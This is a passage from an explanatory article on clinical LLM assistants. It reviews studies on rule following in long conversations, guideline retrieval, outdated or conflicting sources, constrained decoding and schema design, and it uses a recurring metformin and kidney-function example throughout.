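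Next, they added an instruction that named the failures, telling the models not to infer anything about the patient's situation that they couldn't observe and not to move on before the current step was complete. It told them instead to describe the object, give a criterion the patient could check, or ask. With this instruction, the mean error across six models and all three amounts of context was 47.5 percent. The best combination of model and context still produced errors in 28.1 percent of answers.

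Without the instruction, the average over the three amounts of context was 62 percent. That figure comes from the original seven models, but the second test used the three that were still available and three newer ones. The difference of about 15 points therefore combines the effects of the instruction and better models, and the instruction alone may have achieved less. Bali and colleagues also tested the instruction on the same questions that had revealed the errors, which should favour it.

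Some of the remaining errors directly violated the instruction. When a patient asked whether a packet was Vaseline, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed that it appeared to be, although it had no camera. The experts answered that the Vaseline comes in a labelled packet. The rule is easy to understand, but applying it requires identifying that the question is about something the model can't see. "Yes" is also a very common reply to questions ending in "right?", so the instruction has to override a strong tendency to agree.

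More context also caused some errors. After the researchers added the full procedure to the prompt, 35 answers that had not mentioned a later step too early now did, while only 7 changed the other way. The prompt now included the next step, but nothing in it established that the patient had finished the current one.

Many of these errors would do little harm. The rates are also approximate, because GPT-4o graded the answers, and in a sample it agreed with the human graders about 84 percent of the time on whether an answer contained an error. Still, a hospital that writes "never assume what you cannot see" in its system prompt should expect the model to break the rule fairly often.

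### Rules in a long conversation

As a conversation continues, a rule given at the start becomes a smaller share of the text the model has to process. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) measured how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, follows rules over the course of a conversation. They wrote 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which a user adds, changes and withdraws rules such as "use at most 80 words" or "use no commas". Ordinary software can check all of these rules, so the results don't depend on a judge. The model followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% of those in force at the eighth.

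Part of this fall may come from the number of rules. The conversations began with one or two, and three could apply in later turns.

When Varshney and Yadav told the model to write down the current rules before each answer, the share of rules it followed over the whole conversation fell from 0.793 to 0.587. The model's list matched the true one in only 0.3 percent of turns, because it left rules out, mixed rules up and invented new ones from the content of the task. Each faulty list then became part of the input for the answer.

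In a second set of conversations, software worked out which rules were in force and listed them in the prompt at every turn, and the share of those rules that the model followed rose from 0.799 to 0.877. The model obeyed withdrawn rules 38.0 percent of the time when the list included them under a "do not follow" heading, compared with 14.8 percent when the list left them out. At least with a small model, a hospital that replaces its metformin limits should therefore delete the old ones from the system prompt rather than add a sentence telling the model to disregard them.

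Training can reduce this problem, but it can also make it worse. Supervised fine-tuning taught the same model to list its rules correctly in 92 percent of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it also roughly doubled how often the model obeyed withdrawn rules. A short run of direct preference optimization, which used answers that followed a withdrawn rule as the rejected examples, then cut that rate from 24.6 to 9.4 percent.

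Larger and newer models also follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using rules on style, format and length taken from real users' requests. With a single rule, adherence fell by 26 percent on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38 percent with three rules given at the start, and by 63 percent when the user introduced the three one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, adherence fell by at most 12 percent with a single rule but by 25 to 40 percent with several.

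When a user replaced a rule with a new one, models at first followed the new rule about as well as they had followed rules in the first turn. This suggests that restating the rules during a conversation would help larger models too, although Canaverde and colleagues didn't test repeating the same rule.

These experiments used formatting rules that users had typed. *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a setting closer to that of a clinical assistant. It contains 400 medical dialogues, averaging 22 rounds, in which a system prompt sets the assistant's role, workflow and safety limits, and the last message tests whether the model still handles them correctly. GPT-5 did best of 17 models, with 59.75 percent of cases correct. Llama-3.1-8B, the model from the *StateWise* experiment, got 18.25 percent of the text-only cases correct.

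The absolute scores are too pessimistic as an estimate of everyday performance, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that several models had answered incorrectly. The types of failure are more informative:

- In 63 cases, the user challenges the model or asks for something that the system prompt forbids. For example, a user asks for fun games although the assistant may discuss only medicine. GPT-5 handled 57 percent of these cases correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68 percent.
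- In 41 cases, an earlier message in the conversation already breaks the required format, for instance because other software inserted it. Models tend to copy the faulty style and so make further violations more likely. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both handled 61 percent correctly.
- The largest group, with 152 cases, tests memory for details. In one dialogue the user discusses several patients, and the model then attributes one patient's symptoms to another. GPT-5 answered 63 percent of these cases correctly.

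Yang and colleagues also found that average scores across all models on four types of problem that depend on long conversations were lower in 35-round dialogues than in 10-round ones. The longer dialogues are different cases, so they may be harder for reasons other than length. Three open models scored 1 to 7 points higher when allowed to reason before answering.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports a similar drop on real patients' follow-up questions, with GPT-5's mean score for answer quality falling from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. This score does not measure how well the model follows rules, and follow-up questions may simply be harder to answer.

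So the decline also occurs in larger models and in medical dialogue, but its size varies with the model and the number of rules. Losing the only rule in a prompt also differs from losing one of twenty, and a hospital's system prompt may well contain twenty. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better.

The problem matters most for assistants that talk to patients, because those chats can run long, while drafting a note usually takes a single request. In a long chat, the hospital's software can repeat the current rules before each answer, or start a new conversation when the patient changes the subject.

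### Supplying the guideline through retrieval

A system prompt has room for a few dozen rules, while a hospital relies on thousands of pages of guidelines. Many of these guidelines are in models' training data, but models apply them unreliably. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and wrote a conversation around each. Eight models recognised between 71.1 and 89.6 percent of the recommendations when a conversation contained them. They followed 21.8 to 63.2 percent when they had to give the advice themselves, and named the right guideline for 3.6 to 29.7 percent.

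Retrieval puts the relevant text in front of the model at the moment it answers. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, published every step of a system of this kind for the German guideline on cancer of the mouth, a document of 156 pages:

1. The software extracts the text and cuts it into passages of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlap by 64 tokens, so that a short sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them.
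2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A separate index records which words each passage contains.
3. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector q and ranks each passage vector d by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q||d|). It also ranks the passages by the words they share with the question, with rare words counting more.
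4. The software merges the two rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points for its place in each list. A passage that comes third in both gets 2/63, or 0.0317. This puts it just ahead of one that comes first and tenth, with 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307.
5. Another model reads the question alongside each of the 20 best passages and ranks them again.
6. The software adds the top five passages to the prompt and logs them. The language model then writes its answer.

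Searching by meaning finds passages that use different words from the question, such as "renal impairment" for "poor kidney function". Searching by words is better for drug names and codes.

Hospitals usually add an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages and to say when they don't contain the answer. Like any instruction, this one can fail because what the model learned in training still affects its output. The model may fill a gap in the passages from memory, in the same tone as the rest of its answer. The system prompt published by Vollmer and colleagues asked for precise, evidence-based answers and openness about uncertainty, but it did not restrict the model to supplied passages. They used the same prompt with and without retrieval.

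They compared five models with and without the guideline passages on 50 questions. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged each answer against a reference answer from the guideline. It was not given the name of the model that wrote the answer or told whether that model had received the passages. Accuracy is scored from 1 to 5. A citation is resolvable if software can trace it to the supplied passages.

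| Model | Accuracy, without and with retrieval | Judged hallucination, without and with retrieval | Resolvable citations with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08, 4.44 | 26%, 2% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40, 4.34 | 36%, 4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52, 4.38 | 64%, 4% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62, 4.34 | 58%, 6% | 59% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18, 4.48 | 28%, 4% | 89% |

The judged hallucination rate fell from 42 to 4 percent overall. Accuracy gains were large for the three weaker models but not statistically significant for DeepSeek and GPT-5.

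Resolvable citations rose from 0 percent to between 51 and 89 percent. The starting value had to be 0 because a model without passages can't cite a place in them. The rise is still useful because a physician can open the cited section, though that section may not support the sentence that cites it.

Human experts couldn't provide an unbiased check because they could tell which answers had used the guideline. After Vollmer and colleagues removed all citations from the answers, three surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5 percent of the time, so their ratings may reflect what they expected of retrieval. The automated judge saw the same text without citations and agreed closely with the surgeons, but Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the judge was free of the surgeons' bias.

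The hallucination figures also depend on the evaluator. In an earlier round, experts flagged hallucinations in only 1.3 to 10.0 percent of answers from the four open models without retrieval, whereas the judge later found them in 26 to 64 percent. A GPT-5 assistant with access to the guideline had a rate of 7.3 percent in the earlier round, higher than the rates for three of the four open models. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

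There is little doubt that retrieval reduced hallucination. The judged hallucination rate fell in all five models, and it also fell on 25 new questions (from 32 to 1 percent) and on a second guideline (from 40 to 4 percent). Answers with retrieval were shorter, averaging 264 words instead of 484, which leaves less room for false statements, but the reduction remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

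Some of the remaining errors came from the search, which placed 92 percent of the relevant guideline sections among the five passages. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, its accuracy rose to 4.96 and judged hallucination fell to zero. The test was also favourable, because the single guideline the software searched contained an answer to every question.

### When the supplied text is poor or contradictory

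Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined less favourable conditions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, with different evidence in the prompt each time. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. The researchers called the choice of one of these risky options "dangerously overconfident" if the model consistently chose a risky option when they repeated the question.

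| Evidence in the prompt | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many passages as fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

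One distracting or partly conflicting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but it raised high-risk errors by about a third and dangerous overconfidence by almost half. The absolute increase in high-risk errors was small, at about two more per model in 200 questions. The consistency of the models' answers was not a useful warning sign. On a scale where 100 means the same answer every time, consistency on high-risk errors rose slightly from 85.4 to 88.3 when the distracting sentence was present.

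This was a mild test because the rest of the explanation still supported the correct answer. The clinician who wrote the explanation also knew the correct answer, so the 94.1 percent is an upper limit that a hospital can't expect to reach with a search.

The larger problem is that what the software found fell short of the ideal explanation. Passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, improved accuracy by only 2.5 points. The multi-step search found more correct answers than the single search but left more dangerous overconfidence. Filling the prompt with as much text as possible added almost nothing and took 50% longer.

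Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap between this result and the large benefit in the study by Vollmer and colleagues. The questions in that study asked what a particular guideline recommends, and the search usually found the section that answered them. A radiology case requires the model to connect findings with a diagnosis, and an article on the subject may not contain the deciding detail. Retrieval therefore suits questions such as "What is the eGFR limit for metformin?" better than "What is wrong with this patient?"

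Guidelines can also conflict because one has replaced another. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 percent of cases, gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6 percent, and fully incorporated the change in 77.9 percent. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, reached 90.8, 80.2 and 58.5 percent on the same measures.

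Full incorporation is a strict standard because a minor omission can make an answer fail. Two clinicians checked a sample of answers and found that 61 of the 144 that fell short were clinically incorrect, while the others were incomplete but not wrong.

Telling Qwen3-4B to give priority to the update reduced the share of answers that retained outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent and raised clinical correctness from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. The share of answers that included every condition of the new advice rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, which could be chance.

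Outdated content persisted most when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation or which patients it covered. It remained in 10.6 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers when the new guideline covered more patients, compared with 3.0 percent when the guideline only added a recommendation. The current metformin label likewise covers more patients than the European criteria of 2001 did.

The model can detect a conflict between sources only if the search returns both sides. *ARCagent* (2026) points out that standard retrieval finds the most relevant passage and doesn't flag that another source disagrees. The paper proposes a register of known disagreements between guidelines, which the software consults when it ranks passages, so that the language model doesn't have to detect the conflict by itself. The system was built around chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), where authoritative sources contradict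 each other.

A register makes sense when experts disagree and the physician should see both positions. When a regulator has replaced a rule, a hospital can take the simpler step of removing the old document from the collection the assistant searches and archiving a copy for investigators.

### Metformin: both values in view

For the metformin patient, the prompt can contain everything the model needs. The system prompt includes an instruction to use the most recent eGFR, retrieval adds the current label with its threshold of 30, and the record shows eGFR readings of 48 from last year and 27 from yesterday. A strong model will probably advise stopping the drug most of the time.

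The model may still reason from last year's eGFR of 48 instead of yesterday's 27. Last year's note might read "eGFR 48, kidney function stable, continue metformin", which nearly answers the physician's question, while the 27 may be only a number in a table of laboratory results. The instruction makes "stop" more likely, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will have a stronger effect than the note, which makes "continue" more likely.

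Searching the record can make this worse. If the record is too long for the prompt and the software retrieves only parts of it, last year's note, which mentions both metformin and eGFR, matches the question better than the new result, which mentions only eGFR. Because the software selects text by similarity of meaning and not by date, it may leave out the new value of 27, and then even a model that follows its instructions will use the old value of 48.

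None of these studies tested models on two laboratory values from the same patient. The closest evidence on conflicting patient data comes from 98 cases in which Yang and colleagues expected the model to question a wrong term, a vague statement or a contradiction. In one case, the history mentions diarrhoea seven or eight times a day, but the last message says three or four. GPT-5 handled half of the 98 cases correctly, and no other model did much better, although the selection of hard questions again lowers the scores.

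The hospital can make the task easier by using ordinary software to sort the values by date before they reach the model. The prompt would then contain a line such as "Latest eGFR: 27 (yesterday). Previous: 48 (last year)." The software should keep the older value, because a fall from 48 to 27 within a year may itself need urgent investigation.

The hospital could also instruct the model to begin its answer with the eGFR it is using and the date of the test. If the answer opens with "48" and last year's date, the physician has a good chance of noticing the mistake. But the model may ignore this instruction too, unless software outside the model enforces the format.

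## Forcing the format of the answer during generation

Constrained decoding guarantees a required format, such as opening with the eGFR and the date of the test, because software blocks every token that would break it as the model writes. An instruction alone only makes that format likely. The software needs access to the model's token probabilities, so a hospital that rents a closed model depends on what the vendor offers. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* says the output always has the required fields with the right types. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* adds that a field with a fixed list of values can't contain anything else. It also names two exceptions: refusals for safety reasons and answers cut off by a length limit.

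### From a schema to a mask

The required format is usually JSON, which writes data as named fields, for example {"action": "stop"}. A schema lists the fields, their types and their permitted values. For the metformin question it could require the eGFR used (a number), the date of the test, and an action that must be "continue", "stop" or "ask". The software then works as follows:

1. Before generation starts, it turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text character by character.
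2. While the model writes, a parser keeps track of the current position in the grammar. For the text so far, x, it finds the set of permitted next tokens, A(x) = {v : the text x v y is valid for some continuation y}. Inside the action field, "stop" is permitted, and so is the fragment "st", because "op" can follow it.
3. The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly 0. This step is called masking.
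4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again (renormalisation), and then picks a token in the usual way.

If p_i is the model's probability for token i, the masked probability is

q_i = p_i · m_i / Σ_j p_j · m_j

where m_i is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,000, so checking each token against the grammar at every step would be slow. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, do most of the checking in advance and compute the masks for JSON up to 30 times faster than earlier methods. The remaining delay depends heavily on the software. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured a slowdown of less than 4 percent with the program XGrammar. Another program,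 Outlines, slowed four of five models by 9 to 13 percent and took up to 19.5 seconds to prepare a complex schema. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained answers to school mathematics problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as unconstrained ones.

### Masking the metformin answer

Suppose the model is about to fill in the action field for the patient whose eGFR was 48 last year and 27 yesterday. It has written no reasoning, and last year's note has made "continue" the most likely answer. For simplicity, assume each option is a single token.

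| Next output | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| continue | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.59 |
| stop | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.85 = 0.35 |
| ask | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.85 = 0.06 |
| free prose | 0.15 | 0 |

Masking removes the prose, but the wrong action, "continue", is still the most likely. The mask divides the probability of every permitted option by the same number, so "continue" stays five thirds as likely as "stop". If the software always picks the most likely token, it writes "continue" with or without the mask. If it samples according to the probabilities, the mask makes both the correct and the wrong answer more likely.

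The prose that the mask blocks may also have been useful, for example a question such as "Which eGFR is the most recent?" or a sentence that a physician would have recognised as irrelevant. With the mask, the physician sees a neatly filled field even in these cases.

Real options often span several tokens, and the mask can then reverse the model's answer. The model might give a high probability to the fragment "cont" because it is about to write "contraindicated". The mask permits "cont" because "continue" begins the same way, but at the next step it blocks everything except "inue", turning a correct warning into the opposite advice. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call this kind of decoding myopic, because the mask removes tokens that immediately break the grammar but ignores where the remaining ones are likely to lead.

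### A proof that masking does no harm

Despite such cases, there is a sound argument that masking can't make a model less accurate under certain conditions. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compare a model with and without a mask while holding the prompt, the expected format and any prior reasoning fixed. Let Y* be the correct answer, made up of T tokens. Without the mask, its probability P(Y*) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With the mask, the software divides each of these by Z_t, the total probability of all permitted tokens at that step, so

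P_masked(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Every Z_t is a sum of some of the probabilities at that step, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't lower the probability of the correct answer. That probability rises if the mask removes a token with positive probability at any step in generating the answer, as when "stop" rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

The argument holds only if the mask permits the correct answer. If the list of actions lacked "stop", the mask would set the probability of "stop" to 0, however well the model reasoned.

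The proof concerns the expected accuracy of answers drawn at random, but the conclusion also holds when the software always picks the most likely token. If each token of the correct answer was already the most likely at its position and the mask blocks none of them, blocking other tokens does not change the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three types of constraint and tested them on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights:

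- A format constraint fixes only the structure, such as a JSON object with an "answer" field that may hold any text. It helps when the model would otherwise break the format and has little effect when the model already follows it.
- A validity constraint also excludes values that can't be right. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so the answer had to have exactly four letters. In one case the model had correctly listed o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the constraint turned this into "oyaa".
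- A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons, for example by forcing it to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it cost one model 6.6 points on competition mathematics.

Validity constraints gave the most consistent gains. The largest was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama3-8B on the four-name task. Its accuracy was 53.6 percent both without a constraint and with the format constraint alone, and 71.0 percent when the answer also had to have four letters.

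If a patient's latest eGFR is below 30, software could remove "continue" from the permitted actions for metformin. The probability of "stop" would then rise to 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.86, and that of "ask" to 0.14. This gain comes from the software applying the clinical threshold itself, which works only if it uses the right eGFR.

Accuracy can fall when the mask excludes the words a model would normally use. In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", but blocked both words and permitted only alternatives such as "good" or "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. A model that would normally write "discontinue" may therefore do worse when the list of permitted words includes only "stop".

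### Valid but wrong

The most worrying measurements come from Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (2026). Ray gave small models problems with known answers and compared asking for JSON in the prompt with forcing it through a schema. The problems included two-step arithmetic, simple logic and keeping track of who holds a key. The main test used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights and produced 15,000 outputs in five modes, including 3,000 in each of these two.

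Ray also counted outputs that satisfy the schema but are wrong, which few earlier tests had done. A program that checks only the format accepts all of these outputs.

| Test | Valid, asked and forced | Correct, asked and forced | Valid but wrong, asked and forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, mixed problems | 61.5%, 100% | 19.7%, 11.0% | 49.5%, 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mixed problems | 82.6%, 98.9% | 39.0%, 23.7% | 43.6%, 75.2% |
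| Qwen2.5-1.5B, calendar entries | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 48.0% | 8.5%, 52.0% |

In the calendar test, the model had to turn a request into an entry with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Ray ran 200 requests in each mode. All 400 outputs were valid, but 104 entries were wrong with the forced schema, compared with 17 with the prompt alone. In 102 of the 104, only the duration was wrong. One of these entries gave 180 minutes for a meeting requested as 30 minutes.

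The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, so 180 passed. A field for a dose in milligrams would also accept a sixfold error if the schema set no upper limit.

These models are very small, and the problems are artificial. The models were also only 19.7 percent accurate before any constraint, so nobody would use them for this work. The percentages therefore don't predict the error rate of a hospital's assistant. But the model could do the calendar task well, and a monitoring system that tracked only validity would have shown 100 percent throughout.

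### Why the proof and the measurements differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers score answers. Nguyen and colleagues mark an answer wrong if it isn't in the expected format, even when its content is right. Even a JSON object inside code-block markers counts as a failure. Largely because of such rules, Gemma2-9B scored 0 percent on school mathematics when asked for JSON and 86.7 percent when forced to produce it.

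Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model starts its metformin answer with JSON 40 percent of the time and with an ordinary sentence 60 percent of the time. In the JSON it chooses "stop" with probability 0.30, as before, but 80 percent of its sentences correctly advise stopping. By the strict count, the unconstrained model is right 0.4 × 0.30 = 12 percent of the time, and masking raises this to 35 percent. The proof still holds, but a physician who reads both kinds of answer is worse off with the mask, getting correct advice 35 percent of the time instead of 12 + 48 = 60 percent.

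Something similar explains most of the fall in Ray's main test. The 19.7 percent includes correct answers inside broken JSON. Only 12.0 percent of answers were both correct and usable by software, compared with 11.0 percent with the forced schema. But the effect varied widely by model. Both Qwen models also lost usable answers, by 6.1 and 12.6 percentage points, while the third model gained.

The calendar result needs another explanation, because there the prompt alone always produced valid JSON. If the software always picked the most likely token and only the mask differed between the two modes, the mask could turn a correct entry into a wrong one only by blocking part of the correct entry. So either the schema's grammar excluded a form that Ray's checker accepted, or the two modes differed in more than the mask.

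The order of the fields could have interfered with copying the duration. Ray's schema begins with a title, which the request doesn't supply, and puts the duration after the date and start time, although the request mentions the duration first. Ray's checker looks up each field by name, so it accepts any order, but a constrained decoder may impose one. OpenAI's does, according to documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*. Ray doesn't report which order the outputs followed.

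The two modes may also have used different prompts. The published prompt doesn't name fields such as "duration_minutes", yet every output in the prompt-only mode contained them. The model probably received further instructions in that mode, and it's unclear from the paper whether the other mode had them too. Ray also doesn't report whether the software picked the most likely token or sampled one at random.

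Lack of room to reason is a less likely cause here, because the prompt specified JSON only, the model just had to copy the duration, and both modes took about the same time (1.63 and 1.69 seconds per answer).

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. A fault in the decoding software is also possible, since Ray did not repeat the calendar test with a second program, and one model's accuracy in the main test changed with the program used. The result shows that a hospital could turn on a forced schema and lose nearly half its correct answers without getting an error message, though it doesn't refute the proof.

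Lee and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison on six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using mathematics, science and logic problems. They kept the prompt the same and switched only the mask on and off. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the request, which tends to shorten the model's visible reasoning. The proof doesn't rule out the remaining loss, because Lee and colleagues also gave credit for correct answers in a broken format and applied the mask to the reasoning as well as the answer.

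Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and did no worse on average when forced to write JSON. But forcing GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, another data format, cut its accuracy on mathematics by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." For a hospital using a recent commercial model, forced JSON is much less risky than Ray's figures suggest, but less common formats still call for caution.

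### The errors that masking repairs

Chavan measured form and content separately to see whether constrained decoding helps small models catch up with larger ones. The test covered five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights and 14 tasks, such as extracting the items on a receipt. All outputs were valid with constrained decoding, compared with 78.6 to 100 percent of a model's outputs without it.

Content scores also rose, mostly because the constraint corrected format errors. Two models had scored 0 on the receipt because they wrote prices as text ("$4.98") where the schema required a number. With the constraint, they wrote the correct numbers and got perfect scores.

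Forcing the format did not help a model that had missed part of the task. When asked to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model always produced only the search. The schema required at least one action, so the search alone satisfied it. A schema that requires "at least one medicine" would accept a discharge list with the second medicine missing. A slightly larger model produced both actions and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." because the scoring checked only that the field was present.

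With XGrammar, content scores rose with model size, from 0.943 for the smallest model to 0.986 at 1 billion weights, 0.991 at 3 billion and 1.000 for the two largest. The constrained model with 1 billion weights scored well above the unconstrained one with 3 billion (0.777). With only 14 hand-made tasks, the differences among the top scores are too small to mean much. The more useful finding is that masking removes errors of form but not errors of understanding. Consistent with this, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that forcing the schema changed correctness by 0.0 points where models already wrote valid requests to other software.

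Masking can make a model worse at recognising that no listed option applies. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen models a request and ten software tools, and asked them to choose a tool or answer "None". The mask always permitted "None". For the smallest model in English, adding the mask raised correct tool choices from 16.5 to 43.0 percent but cut correct refusals to choose from 59.0 to 35.5 percent. Compared with fully free answers, correct refusals fell clearly in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and rose clearly in none.

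The software always picked the most likely token, so the mask must have blocked the wording the model would have used to decline. For example, the scoring accepted a sentence that contained "None", but the mask permitted only the word itself. The metformin schema therefore needs to include "ask", but that may not be enough, because a small model that would have asked a question in prose may choose "continue" when it has to fill in the field.

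Constraining the format can make even large models less accurate. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, tested 21 models on four data-entry tasks. Hermes-4-405B, which has 405 billion weights, got 92.5 percent right at the first attempt when it was only asked for JSON and 35.0 percent when its output was constrained. With up to three rounds of error messages and corrections, it reached 100 percent under the constraint. A 70-billion-weight model from the same family fell from 75.0 to 37.5 percent. Most of the other models did about as well or better with the constraint, and one small model rose from 0 to 75 percent.

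Matveev attributes the fall in Hermes to interference with the model's natural probabilities, but did not test this. The evidence is also limited, because the ten runs per task used settings that make a model repeat its answers, so each percentage is based on little more than four different answers. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a large model is safe to constrain, and has to test the particular combination of model, decoding software and schema.

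### Reasoning first, constraining last

The remedy with the best support is to let the model reason in ordinary text and apply the mask only to the final answer. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, explain why this should help. They call the total probability of the permitted tokens at a step the "feasible mass", α. It is the same quantity as Z_t in the proof. Masking changes the model's probabilities at that step by

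log(1 / α)

on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In the metformin field α is 0.85, so the change is only 0.16. If the model wants to begin with a sentence and gives the opening brace of the JSON a probability of 0.02, the change is 3.9. The software forces the brace anyway, and the model has to continue from a text it would hardly ever have written itself. The measure captures how strongly the mask intervenes, which isn't the same as how much harm it does.

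Reddy and colleagues illustrate the effect with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. When the model had to answer directly in JSON, it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. When it first wrote a free draft, it assigned a probability of nearly 1 to the correct answer, 14. The draft also made the JSON tokens more likely, so the mask had less to change.

There are several ways to apply this in practice:

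- The software calls the model twice. The first call produces a free answer, and the second copies it into the schema under constraint. On school mathematics, this raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights from 15.2 to 39.0 percent in the tests by Reddy and colleagues. Across six models and four sets of problems, the average rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent.
- A single call starts without a mask, and a trigger token switches the mask on for the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens, whereas two calls nearly doubled the number of tokens.
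- The schema itself contains a field for reasoning, placed before the answer. OpenAI's example for a mathematics tutor lists the steps first and the final answer last. This is the simplest option, but the model still has to reason inside JSON. On the four-name task, Llama3-8B scored 2.0 percent this way and 71.0 percent with a trigger token. Two smaller models showed gaps of more than 50 points as well. For six of the seven Qwen models, however, the difference was less than 7 points, and one of them did slightly better with the reasoning field.
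- Models with a built-in reasoning stage can complete it before the mask applies.

Lee and colleagues compared using two calls against using built-in reasoning over 72 combinations of model, task and format. Two calls improved accuracy significantly in 42 combinations and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Built-in reasoning improved it in 43 and reduced it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Two calls look safer for a hospital that cares more about avoiding new errors than about the average gain, although they take longer.

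Ray also recommends applying the format constraint late. In a small study with 20 examples per problem type, 40.7 percent of answers were correct when the model reasoned first and the answer was formatted afterwards, against 26.8 percent when the schema was forced directly. Validity was 100 percent and 99 percent, respectively. For the calendar task, ordinary software reformatted the answers from the prompt-only mode, and accuracy stayed at 91.5 percent. Accuracy could hardly have changed, since the software only rewrote existing entries, but the result shows that a hospital can guarantee the format without forcing the model to produce it.

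Most of the gains from reasoning before answering come from mathematics and logic, where a model needs intermediate steps. Copying a drug name from a letter requires fewer steps, and in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), having the model reason before answering brought only modest gains.

For the metformin patient, the model would first write something like "The latest eGFR is 27, from yesterday. This is below 30, so metformin is contraindicated." When it reaches the action field, "stop" might have a probability of 0.96 and "continue" 0.02, so the mask does little more than exclude stray text. But if the model reasons from last year's note and writes "eGFR 48, kidney function stable", "continue" will be as probable as "stop" was, and the mask will allow it.

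## Designing the fields the model must fill in

A mask enforces whatever the schema contains, so the remaining errors depend partly on how the hospital designed the fields. The metformin schema described so far has fields for a numeric eGFR, a date and an action. If a patient's record contains no eGFR, the model cannot fill in that field truthfully, because it accepts only a number.

### When the record has no answer

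In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested 13 models on questions that the supplied text could not answer. One question was how people had reacted to a social media post, but the text included only the post and its counts of 12,400 likes and 870 replies, not what any reply said. The models answered in prose, in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in a form with required fields and no such option.

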